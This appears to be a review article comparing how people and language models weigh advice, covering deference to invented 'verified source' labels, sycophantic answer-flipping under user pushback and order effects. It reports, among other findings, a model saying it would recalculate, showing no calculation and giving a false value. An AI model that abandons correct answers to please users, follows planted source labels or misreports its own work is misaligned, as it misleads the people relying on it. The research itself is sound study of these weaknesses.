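# Susceptibility of AI agents to misleading advisors: deference, source labels and order of presentation

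## The decision-maker, the advisor and how being misled is measured

People and language models often take advice before they settle on an answer, and some of that advice is wrong. Psychologists have studied how people give up a right answer for a wrong one that others suggest since the 1950s, and computer scientists now run similar experiments on language models. Much of this work examines whether the advice conflicts with what the decision-maker already thinks, the order in which advice arrives, and what the decision-maker is told about its source.

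In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, whether the moon Ophelia belongs to Uranus or Saturn. It correctly answered Uranus. They then asked the same question in a fresh prompt, with a note at the top saying that the answer was Saturn according to "the verified source", and the model answered Saturn. The researchers had invented the source, and the note gave no reason for its claim. Notes of this kind led Qwen3.5-27B to the wrong answer on 44.9% of the trivia questions it had answered correctly without one. The rate was between about 45% and 88% for six other models, but only 0.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

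### The judge-advisor set-up

Psychologists have a standard laboratory arrangement for studying advice, the judge-advisor system. Sniezek and Buckley helped to establish it in a 1995 paper on cueing and cognitive conflict, and Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the research that followed in 2006. A participant, the "judge", reads a question and writes down a first answer. One or more advisors then suggest answers of their own. The judge reads the advice and gives a final answer, and nobody else has a say in it, which separates the arrangement from a jury or a committee. The advisor need not outrank the judge, or the judge the advisor; a friend who recommends a restaurant fits the scheme. (In AI research a "judge" is usually a model that grades other models' work, so "decision-maker" is the safer word.)

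Experimenters need the decision-maker's first answer to tell whether the advice had any effect. A final answer that matches the advice is not enough, because the decision-maker may have held that view all along.

A language model becomes the decision-maker whenever its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) contains someone else's answer. A user may add a hint to a question. In a system of several models, each may read the others' answers. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may hand part of a job to a sub-agent and then read the sub-agent's report. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) closely copies the human experiment. The model answers alone, reads one line from each of six invented peers ("Mary: I go with (B)"), and answers again with its first answer still in the conversation.

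These experiments do not copy the human ones exactly. A person remembers having answered a question, but a model in such an experiment retains nothing from one prompt to the next unless the experimenter includes it in the prompt. Researchers can therefore ask the same question twice, once with advice and once without, and neither run affects the other. Kumar and Chopra used this very clean comparison for Ophelia. However, the model in the second run had no first answer to abandon, so a "changed" answer in such a study means that the two runs differed, not that the model changed its mind as a person would.

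People and models also differ in what they can know about an advisor. People can often see who is talking to them, but a model has only the text. The source label is part of that text, so anyone who can write into the prompt can also write "verified source".

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, psychologists measure how far the final estimate moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

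Suppose someone first guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an advisor guess 160, and settles on 120. The estimate has moved 20 of the 60 sweets between the first guess and the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 20/60, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula fails when the advice equals the first guess, because it then divides by zero. The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In this example, a final guess of 90 gives −0.17.

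The weight does not measure whether moving the estimate made it more accurate. Going from 100 to 120 cuts the error from 50 to 30 if the jar holds 150 sweets, but raises it from 10 to 30 if the jar holds 90.

### Harmful and beneficial revision

Multiple-choice answers do not lie on a scale, so researchers count changes. Harmful revision is giving up a right answer for a wrong one after advice, and beneficial revision is the reverse. Write *t* for the right answer, *a*₀ for the first answer and *a*f for the final one. Qu and colleagues then define the two rates as

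harmful revision rate = P(*a*f ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*)

beneficial revision rate = P(*a*f = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*)

where the bar means "among cases in which". Take a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. An experimenter gives it wrong advice on those 80, and it gives up 20 of them: a harmful revision rate of 25%. The experimenter gives it right advice on the other 20, and it corrects 12: a beneficial revision rate of 60%. The second percentage is much the larger, yet the model finishes with 72 right answers where it began with 80, because it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

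Many studies report a single "flip rate", the share of all answers that change. In this example, it is 32%. Suppose a second model abandons 15 of its 80 right answers and corrects 17 of its 20 wrong ones. Its flip rate is also 32%, and it finishes with 82 right answers. The flip rate alone does not distinguish the two models.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found two real models that differ in this way. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a long chain of additions and subtractions and asked whether the result was above or below a threshold. After the model answered, a scripted user replied that they were fairly confident of the opposite. Sonnet was 51 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, largely because it redid the calculation. Haiku was 16.5 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one. In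 one transcript, Haiku said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a value of 94, just over the threshold of 93.5. The true value was 87, so its first answer ("smaller") had been right.

Some answers change without any advice, so a study has to subtract those changes to measure the advice's effect. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions that it gets right only some of the time. When Ni ran the questions again without a note, 5.2% of the right answers became wrong, because computation on graphics chips is not perfectly repeatable. With a bare note naming a wrong option, 27.6% became wrong, so the note accounts for about 22 percentage points. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 21.4% became right on a repeat run and 80.2% did so after a bare note naming the right option, a gain of about 59 points.

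By these figures the model was easier to correct than to mislead. Qu and colleagues found the opposite in four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Compared with peers who disagreed among themselves, six peers united on a wrong answer raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six peers united on the right answer raised beneficial revision only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict. Ni picked questions on which the model wavers, so it can easily drop its wrong answers there. Qu and colleagues did not choose questions by how the models performed on them, so the models' first errors probably fell mostly on hard questions, and they note that a bare answer from a peer offers little help in working out a hard question. The designs also differ in the model, the number of advisors and whether the first answer stays in view, so neither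 result shows how language models take advice in general.

How often a model appears to be misled also depends on which answers a study counts. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then chose that option in 21.4% of all its answers, but in 10.1% of its answers to questions it had answered correctly without the advice. The higher figure includes questions that GPT-5.4 would have missed anyway, perhaps sometimes by choosing the same option. Even the lower figure includes lucky guesses, since a model can pick the right letter without knowing why. Ni addresses this in part of the study by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all seven trial runs.

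### How much weight advice deserves

A harmful revision is a bad outcome, but it is not always a mistake in reasoning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a benchmark. Suppose a question has two options and the decision-maker is 75% sure of option A. An advisor who is right 70% of the time on such questions picks B. Either A is right and the advisor slipped, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, or B is right and the advisor got it, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The chance that A is right is therefore

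0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.56

The decision-maker should be much less confident than before but should still answer A. If the advisor is instead right 80% of the time, the two products become 0.15 and 0.20, the chance that A is right falls to 0.15/0.35, or 43%, and the decision-maker should switch to B.

Following the advisor becomes the better choice once the advisor's reliability exceeds the decision-maker's own confidence, here 75%. The same threshold holds with four options if the advisor's errors and the decision-maker's doubts are spread evenly over the remaining options. The calculation assumes that the two err independently. If both learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, the advisor deserves less weight than their track record suggests.

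Following advice is often rational even when the advice is wrong, and the error lies in giving it too much or too little weight. Most experiments on models make this hard to judge, because the experimenter deliberately supplies wrong advice and the model isn't told that it is wrong. Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge this about their own results, but one part of their study comes close to testing how advice is weighted. They described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the source gave.

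| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responds to the stated reliability in the way the benchmark requires, but we can't tell whether it does so by the right amount without knowing how confident it was in each answer. Qwen3-32B followed a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is nearly always right, which no consistent weighting of the stated reliability would produce. GPT-5.4 looks the most robust when the stated reliability is 90%, but it answered only 46% of the questions correctly unaided. Unless it could identify those questions very accurately, it would gain by following a source that really was right 90% of the time.

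By the same benchmark, a large shift can be reasonable. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) recorded the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave to "yes" and "no" on reading-comprehension questions, before and after adding a line that attributed the wrong answer to nine experts. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, moved towards the experts' answer by 7.97 on average. Under Bayes' rule, that is about the shift warranted by nine independent experts who are each right 71% of the time. When the line described the nine as other language models, the shift was 3.70, which fits advisors who are right 60% of the time. The advisors in the experiment were right only half the time, so they deserved no weight, but the model could not have learned that from a single prompt. Nine experts who all agree may not be independent, however, and a careful decision-maker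 would give them less weight for that reason.

### Why a decision-maker agrees

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in 1955. Under informational influence, people treat the answers of others as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, they go along because they want to fit in. Both can operate at once, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, where a lone participant judged the length of lines after a group had agreed on a wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two by letting some participants answer anonymously. Bayes' rule covers only informational influence, because a wish to fit in is not evidence about the length of a line.

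A language model in an experiment faces no social consequences for disagreeing, so Bajaj and Tiganj interpret its deference as a learned rule of thumb that expert opinion is good evidence, a learned habit of complying with cues in the prompt, or both. The habit may come from post-training, in which developers train a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training rewards cooperative answers, and a model may generalise from cooperating with the user to accepting any answer the prompt presents as someone's opinion.

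The best-known form of deference is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is the closest equivalent in language models to normative influence, though it can look exactly like a reasonable update on what the user knows. Deference is the wider term because the advisor may also be a document, a tool or another model. Kumar and Chopra compared deference to sources and to users by attributing the same wrong answers to either a verified source or a user who claimed to be an expert in the field. For GPT-5.4, attribution to the source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while attribution to the user lowered it by 3.1. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two effects were of similar size. The two attributions also differed in wording and position in the prompt, so the identity of the advisor does not fully explain the gap for GPT-5.4.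 The gap is still large enough that a low score on a sycophancy test does not guarantee that a model will resist a false claim in a document it retrieves.

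## How people treat advice that contradicts them

The language models described above often gave up right answers when an invented source contradicted them. People who hear from a single advisor usually make the opposite mistake and change their answers too little. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) bases much of its account of advice on it. In one of the paper's experiments, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate, and gave a final one. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) puts the average weight of advice in that experiment at 0.29. The students learned the right date after each final answer, so they could see how good the advice had been.

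Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a similar experiment without that feedback. Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions about dates. A computer then showed each question again, with the student's estimate beside one drawn at random from the answers of 50 earlier students. Students earned a shekel for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The average weight on the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. In Yaniv's sample question, the student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the advisor says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint is almost exactly right, while a weight of 0.27 gives 1885.

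Half is the usual benchmark because averaging cancels errors. Suppose that the decision-maker and the advisor are equally accurate, that their errors are independent with variance σ², and that neither leans consistently too high or too low. If the advice gets weight *w*, the final estimate has

error variance = (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²σ²

The typical error is lowest at *w* = 0.5, where it is 29% smaller than that of one person alone. At *w* = 0.27 it is still 22% smaller, so moving about a quarter of the way toward the advice gives most of the benefit. Yaniv's results fit this well, with the students' average error falling by 20%, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv also worked out the best weight for each answer, which averaged 0.44, and calculated that adding the missing 0.17 to the weight for every answer would have cut the error by only another 3% to 6%. Egocentric discounting was therefore a consistent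 error in this experiment, but it reduced accuracy only slightly.

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way toward the advice. That figure may be too high, because their tests suggest that studies finding less movement are missing from the published record. Averages for single data sets ranged from 11%, among German students estimating calories, to 75%, among German children aged four or five deciding how much to feed animals. Age, gender and national culture did not predict how far participants moved, although few of the samples included children or old people. The description of the advisor did predict it, with participants moving 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of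 the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or forecasting.

### Keeping, averaging and adopting

An average weight of 0.27 can combine very different responses to advice. In Yaniv's experiment, the weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of the answers, 0.7 or more in 22%, and near the middle in only 20%. Soll and Larrick showed in 2009 that people either choose one of the two estimates or average them, a difference that the average weight conceals. People usually choose, but most of the participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

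How much people benefit from a given average weight on advice depends on their mix of strategies. Someone who keeps their own estimate on 73% of questions and adopts the advice on the other 27% has an average weight of 0.27, but gains nothing from the advice unless they can tell which questions the advisor knows better.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 answers from 49 experiments into refusals, compromises and full adoptions (*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, 2026). Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, though refusals outnumbered compromises in some experiments. Compromise here includes any partial shift, whether 5% or 50%, so the finding may correct Soll and Larrick less than it appears to. A single advisor's wrong suggestion often leaves a person's answer unchanged and occasionally replaces it.

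### Why people hold on to their own answers

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's, which makes the advice look weaker than it is. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own answer. As predicted, the more accurate half of Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half 0.33. However, this result does not settle the matter, because people with a realistic idea of their own ability would show the same pattern whether or not they could see the advisor's reasons.

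Trouche and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2018. On some questions they secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw their own estimate presented as the advice and the other person's as their own. If access to reasons were the cause, participants should have leaned towards the estimate labelled as advice, since that was the one they had reasons for. Instead, they leaned towards the estimate they believed was theirs. This is strong evidence against Yaniv's explanation, at least as a complete one.

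Overconfidence may not fully explain why people give their own estimates more weight than advice. It fits the behaviour of Yaniv's students, who trusted themselves more than their advisors even though they were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 56 years against 50. But it doesn't easily explain a result in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011). Participants tended to average when they combined other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when they revised their own. Both tasks came with identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements, which should have narrowed the difference between the tasks if people simply didn't know how accurate they were.

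A third possibility is that discounting advice is a sensible habit that only looks like a mistake in the laboratory. In the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that too much trust can be very harmful outside the laboratory, where advisors may be careless or dishonest. The benchmark of one half assumes an honest advisor, and participants have only the experimenter's word that the advisor is honest. This account fits the label-swapping result, since a wary person should guard whatever they take to be their own view. It is also hard to refute, because almost any low weight on advice is right for someone who is suspicious enough.

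### Near and distant advice

Yaniv ran two further experiments to see whether people discount advice more when it is further from their own estimate. In the first, with 48 students, the computer picked near, intermediate or far advice from a pool of 120 real answers, at average distances of 24, 50 and 94 years. In the second, with 76 students, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting 15 to 20, 40 to 45 or 70 to 75 years. The table shows the weights, with the students in each experiment split by the accuracy of their first estimates.

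| Students | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, more accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up advice, more accurate half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up advice, less accurate half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, well-informed students discounted advice more when it was far from their own estimates. Less-informed students did so only when the advice was made up. Yaniv suggests that a knowledgeable person who meets a very different answer concludes that the advisor is wrong, while a less knowledgeable person suspects their own estimate. Both conclusions are reasonable. For example, someone whose guesses are usually within 30 years of the truth has good reason to doubt an answer 90 years from their own.

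Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that three categories were too coarse to show the shape of the effect. They asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that differed from their first estimate by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%. The weight students gave the advice was low when it was closest to their estimate, rose steeply with distance, and then declined slowly. When the advice was only 5% away, they kept their own estimate about 80% of the time. The same curve appeared when other students estimated calories, and again when the advice was up to 150% away. A fourth experiment compared fine steps with a few fixed distances and found no difference in how people responded, so Yaniv's categories probably hid the dip at the near end without changing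 how people behaved.

The two sets of experiments therefore agree that people give far advice a smaller weight, but disagree about near advice. Yaniv drew on social judgement theory, an account of attitude change in which very distant messages can move people less in absolute terms than moderately distant ones. Schultze and colleagues instead found that the shift kept growing with distance, and Yaniv's own figures are consistent with this. The more accurate students in the first distance experiment gave a weight of 0.33 to near advice, which was some 24 years from their own estimates, so they shifted by about 8 years. They gave a weight of 0.17 to far advice, which was some 94 years away, and shifted by about 16 years. So a wildly wrong suggestion can pull an estimate further off than a slightly wrong one, even though people give it less weight.

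When advice was close to their own estimates, the students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments barely changed those estimates but became more confident in them. Such advice can thus entrench a wrong answer.

Kappes and colleagues reported a related asymmetry in 2020. Participants judged whether the price of a property was above or below a given amount and bet money on their answer. They then saw a partner's answer and bet, and could change their own bet. When the partner agreed, a large bet by the partner raised the participant's bet more than a small one did. When the partner disagreed, the size of the partner's bet made much less difference. Participants noticed the disagreement but largely failed to use how sure the partner was, which would have helped them decide when to give way.

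### Which advisors people choose

Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to ask for advice. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments on this choice, with 360 participants in the analysis. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or dated events from the twentieth century. They first worked with two computer-generated advisors in turn and then chose one of them for each new question. Some participants in the dates task learned whether their answers were right, and the rest got no feedback.

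The advisors differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the participant's first answer, or in both. Accuracy and agreement tend to go together, because an accurate advisor will agree more often with anyone who is usually right. In the dots task, the researchers separated them almost completely. One advisor agreed 77% of the time and the other 52%, while both were right 71% of the time. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first advisor named in each row. An asterisk marks a share that differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

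| Advisors on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

Without feedback, participants preferred the advisor who agreed with them more. When they got feedback, they chose the more accurate advisor, and did so overwhelmingly when the other advisor agreed with them more. The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between 63% and 52% could be due to chance. The even split in the bottom row also doesn't mean that participants were all indifferent, since some chose the agreeing advisor every time and others never did.

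### When agreement is good evidence

Preferring an advisor who agrees sounds like vanity, but it can be a fair way to judge accuracy when no one reveals the right answers. Take a question with two options. The participant is right with probability *p*, the advisor is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

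Participants in the dots task were right 71% of the time. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 62.6% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54.2%. Over 60 practice questions the difference is about five agreements, which a person might notice. In the dates task participants were right only 59% of the time, so the two advisors would agree with them about 55% and 52% of the time. Over 15 practice questions the difference is less than one agreement, which probably explains why participants in the dates task could not pick out the better advisor without feedback. Someone who is right half the time would agree equally often with both advisors, so agreement could not help them tell which was better.

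The method fails when the advisor's answers depend on the participant's. When the dots task set agreement against accuracy, the agreeing advisor endorsed the participant's first answer 80% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, and was itself right on only 62.6% of questions. A participant who knew their own accuracy could have noticed that this advisor agreed too often, because even a perfect advisor would have agreed with them only 71% of the time.

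An overconfident participant would misjudge both advisors' accuracy. Suppose someone believes they are right 90% of the time but is actually right 71% of the time. Solving the formula for *a*, they would put the agreeing advisor's accuracy at 87.5% and the accurate advisor's at 66%, although the accurate advisor is right 80% of the time. Now suppose they are 75% sure of an answer and the advisor contradicts it. If they follow any advisor whose reliability exceeds their own confidence, they will give way to the agreeing advisor and overrule the accurate one. Both decisions are usually wrong. When the agreeing advisor dissents, the participant's first answer is still right 71% of the time, because this advisor's dissent is unrelated to the truth. When the accurate advisor dissents, the first answer is right only 38% of the time.

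An advisor could therefore gain people's trust by agreeing with them and later use it to get a wrong suggestion accepted. Jaquiery and Yeung report which advisor people chose, not how far each advisor swayed them, so they did not test this. Pescetelli and Yeung tested part of it in 2021 and found that people were more influenced by advisors who had agreed with them more often. The effect was strongest without feedback but persisted with it. None of the experiments described here had an advisor agree for a while and then give a deliberately wrong answer, so how far that answer would sway people is unknown. Feedback would probably limit how often this worked, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

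## When advice contradicts a language model's own answer

People usually change their answers too little after hearing from a single advisor. A language model can change its answer far too much or hardly at all, depending partly on whether its earlier answer is still in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They could hide the model's first answer from it and ask again, a method with no human equivalent.

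### The two-turn experiment

Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% higher or lower than the right one, a gap chosen so that Gemma would get about three-quarters of the questions right. Gemma answered "a" or "b", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often Gemma was right, and used the result as a measure of its confidence. They did not show this measure to Gemma.

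The second prompt repeated the question and included either Gemma's first answer or "xx" in its place. It then gave another language model's answer, which was the same option, the opposite one, or "xx", and said how often this advisor was right on such questions, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Gemma could keep its answer or change it. There were 36 versions of the second prompt, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions with each. The advisor did not exist, so its stated accuracy was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Gemma's first answer was right about three-quarters of the time, and opposing advice was wrong in those cases.

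Faced with opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases when the prompt hid that answer and in 39.2% when the prompt showed it. Blank advice gives a baseline. With the answer hidden, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers on a second look, judging by the paper's averages, and with the answer shown it changed none. (As in Kumar and Chopra's comparison, a "change" with the answer hidden means only that two runs differed.)

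Seeing its own answer gives a model no new information about the city, because the model could work the answer out again. Kumaran and colleagues call the tendency to stick with a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, and they tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma copies whichever letter it sees. They gave it a trivial task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and presented the wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The second was that anything in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was there. Showing Gemma its own answer still reduced the rate at which it changed its answer from 33.2% to 17.2%.

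### Too much weight on opposition

If Gemma is 80% sure of option b and an advisor with a stated accuracy of 70% picks a, Bayes' rule says its confidence in b should fall to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. That is a drop of 17 points, and Gemma should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by 2.58 times the correct amount overall when the advice disagreed, but rose by only 1.10 times the correct amount when it agreed. In the example, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would take Gemma from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to a.

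Kumaran and colleagues argue from this contrast that Gemma was not simply sycophantic, since a sycophantic model should overrate agreement too. The two ratios make this argument look stronger than it is, because confidence can't exceed 100%. In the example, agreeing advice should raise Gemma's confidence from 80% to 90%, so even a rise to 100% would be no more than twice the correct increase.

With its own answer hidden, Gemma nearly always switched to the advisor's answer when its confidence was below a certain level, and rarely did so above it. Under Bayes' rule, it should switch when its confidence is below the advisor's stated accuracy.

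| Advisor's stated accuracy | Correct threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When the stated accuracy was higher than this, Gemma switched almost every time, so there was no threshold to estimate. In effect, it treated an advisor no better than chance as if it were right 77% of the time. Gemma's behaviour in the other two rows may be defensible. According to the prompt, the advisor had trained on the same dataset, so it would probably do better than its average on questions that were easy for Gemma. An advisor that is right 70% of the time might be right 90% of the time on those. This can't explain the first row, because the prompt described 50% as chance.

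The thresholds also depend on how the researchers measured confidence. A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), found that the probabilities a model gives to its answers track the evidence and whether the answer is right, while the confidence it states in words tracks its readiness to commit to an answer. The two-turn experiment used the probabilities, which are better for comparison with Bayes' rule.

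When Gemma saw both its own answer and opposing advice, two errors nearly cancelled out. Seeing its answer beside blank advice left its confidence 21 points too high on average, and reading opposing advice with its answer hidden left it 30 points too low. With both visible, its confidence was about 9 points too high. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that Gemma still gave the opposing advice twice its proper weight in this case, but they assume that seeing the answer raises confidence by the same amount whatever the advice is.

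This complicates the contrast with people. Yaniv's students saw their own estimates beside the advice, so their situation was closest to the condition in which Gemma saw its own answer. In that condition Gemma stuck to its answer slightly too much, as people do. It overreacted most clearly when its answer was hidden, a condition people can't be in. The causes still seem to differ. People give opposing advice too little weight, while Gemma gave it too much but switched less when it could see its own answer. Gemma also switched more often when an opposing advisor had a higher stated accuracy, whereas participants in the property-price study by Kappes and colleagues largely ignored how sure an opposing partner was.

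### Newer models

Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. The Google and OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on newer models.

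In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models answered correctly on their own. The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, including when they had already given their own answer. Ni and Zou (2026) reported that hiding a model's earlier answer makes it adopt a majority's wrong answer more often.

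Gemma's 85% is a poor guide to how often a current model will give way, because the rate varies widely with the model and the user's wording. Huang and Zhang asked eleven recent models whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, and had a scripted user push back. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than without pushback, while Opus 5 changed its verdict no more often. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 runs, nine-tenths of which included a line from the user. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite verdict, but only 4.7 points more often when the user said "I don't think your answer is right." Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger increase with the second line (21.7 points) than with the first (13.1). Huang and Zhang did not score these verdicts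 as right or wrong, and a model that is steady on moral questions may not be steady on others.

### Replaying a worked answer

In the two-turn experiment, the visible answer was a single letter. Ni tested what happens when the model can also see reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B first answered each question with a few sentences of explanation, which Ni saved. A new prompt then gave the question, one of seven lead-ins, and the advice. Bare advice was "Another participant says the answer is" followed by a letter. Argued advice added a false explanation that Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible.

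The table shows how often Qwen's final answer was wrong when its saved answer was right. It covers questions that Qwen got right in three to five of seven trial runs.

| What comes before the advice | No advice | Bare wrong advice | Argued wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Its own reasoning and answer | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| The same text as another participant's solution | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% |
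| Its own answer only | 3.7% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| The same answer as another participant's | 0.0% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| A worked solution for a different wrong option, as its own | 18.0% | 37.6% | 51.3% |
| Filler, as its own | 6.9% | 24.4% | 46.8% |

Some lead-ins change answers even without advice, so Ni subtracted those changes (the first column) before comparing the lead-ins. On that measure, Qwen's own worked answer reduced the effect of bare advice by 22.3 points and the effect of advice with an argument by 16.3. The same text under another participant's name reduced them by 22.2 and 15.8 points. Filler sentences such as "Let me take a moment before deciding" had no detectable effect, so seeing that it has already written something isn't enough to protect the model. Its own answer without the reasoning helped a good deal against bare advice, but protected it clearly less than the full text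 did against advice with an argument.

Seeing its own reasoning also made Qwen less likely to correct wrong answers. Right advice without an explanation corrected 80.2% of Qwen's wrong answers when nothing came before it, but only 23.3% when it followed Qwen's mistaken reasoning. Part of this drop occurred because Qwen corrected itself less often when it could see its reasoning, even without advice. After allowing for this, the drop is still about 40 percentage points. Adding a true explanation to the right advice raised the correction rate to 71.4% with the reasoning in view and 95.0% without it.

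### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the choice-supportive bias to a drive for self-consistency, in which a model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own. They tested this by telling Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. This is a backwards use of evidence, since only another model's answer could give Gemma new information about the city. People behaved similarly when Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped the labels on two estimates, and participants favoured the one they believed was theirs.

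Ni found no such effect of ownership, but the two results may be compatible. A model can check the reasons in a worked solution no matter who wrote it, whereas the only reason to trust a bare letter is its author. If this is right, ownership should matter in Ni's experiment when the prompt shows an answer without reasoning. The table fits this prediction for argued advice, with 30.9% harmful revision when the answer was Qwen's own and 40.3% when it was another participant's. However, about a fifth of Qwen's replies in the second condition hit the length limit before reaching a usable answer, and those missing answers could reverse the result.

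Whether reasoning is presented as the model's own might also matter more when the first answer is wrong. Given bare correct advice, Qwen corrected 23.3% of wrong answers when the mistaken reasoning appeared as its own and 44.8% when it appeared as someone else's. Both figures are uncertain, and Ni did not test the difference between them. The difference would fit a 2026 paper by Tsui, which Huang and Zhang cite as finding that models under-correct errors presented as their own.

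Reliance on reasoning already in the prompt is therefore a better description of what protected Qwen's right answers than "commitment to its own answer". It would also explain why mistaken reasoning blocks corrections. Ni's data can't rule out an ownership effect of about five points, but most of the 22-point protection against bare advice did not depend on whose text it was. Commitment may still be the right word for how Gemma treats a single letter, but its response to the planted even-number answers shows that a model doesn't defend every answer attributed to it. Huang and Zhang found much the same with answers that models had really given. When they replayed a moral verdict that a model gave only occasionally, nine of ten models dropped it 33 to 77 points more often after a user confidently disagreed than without pushback. What the user said made little difference, so the models were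 mostly returning to their usual answer.

### Planted derivations

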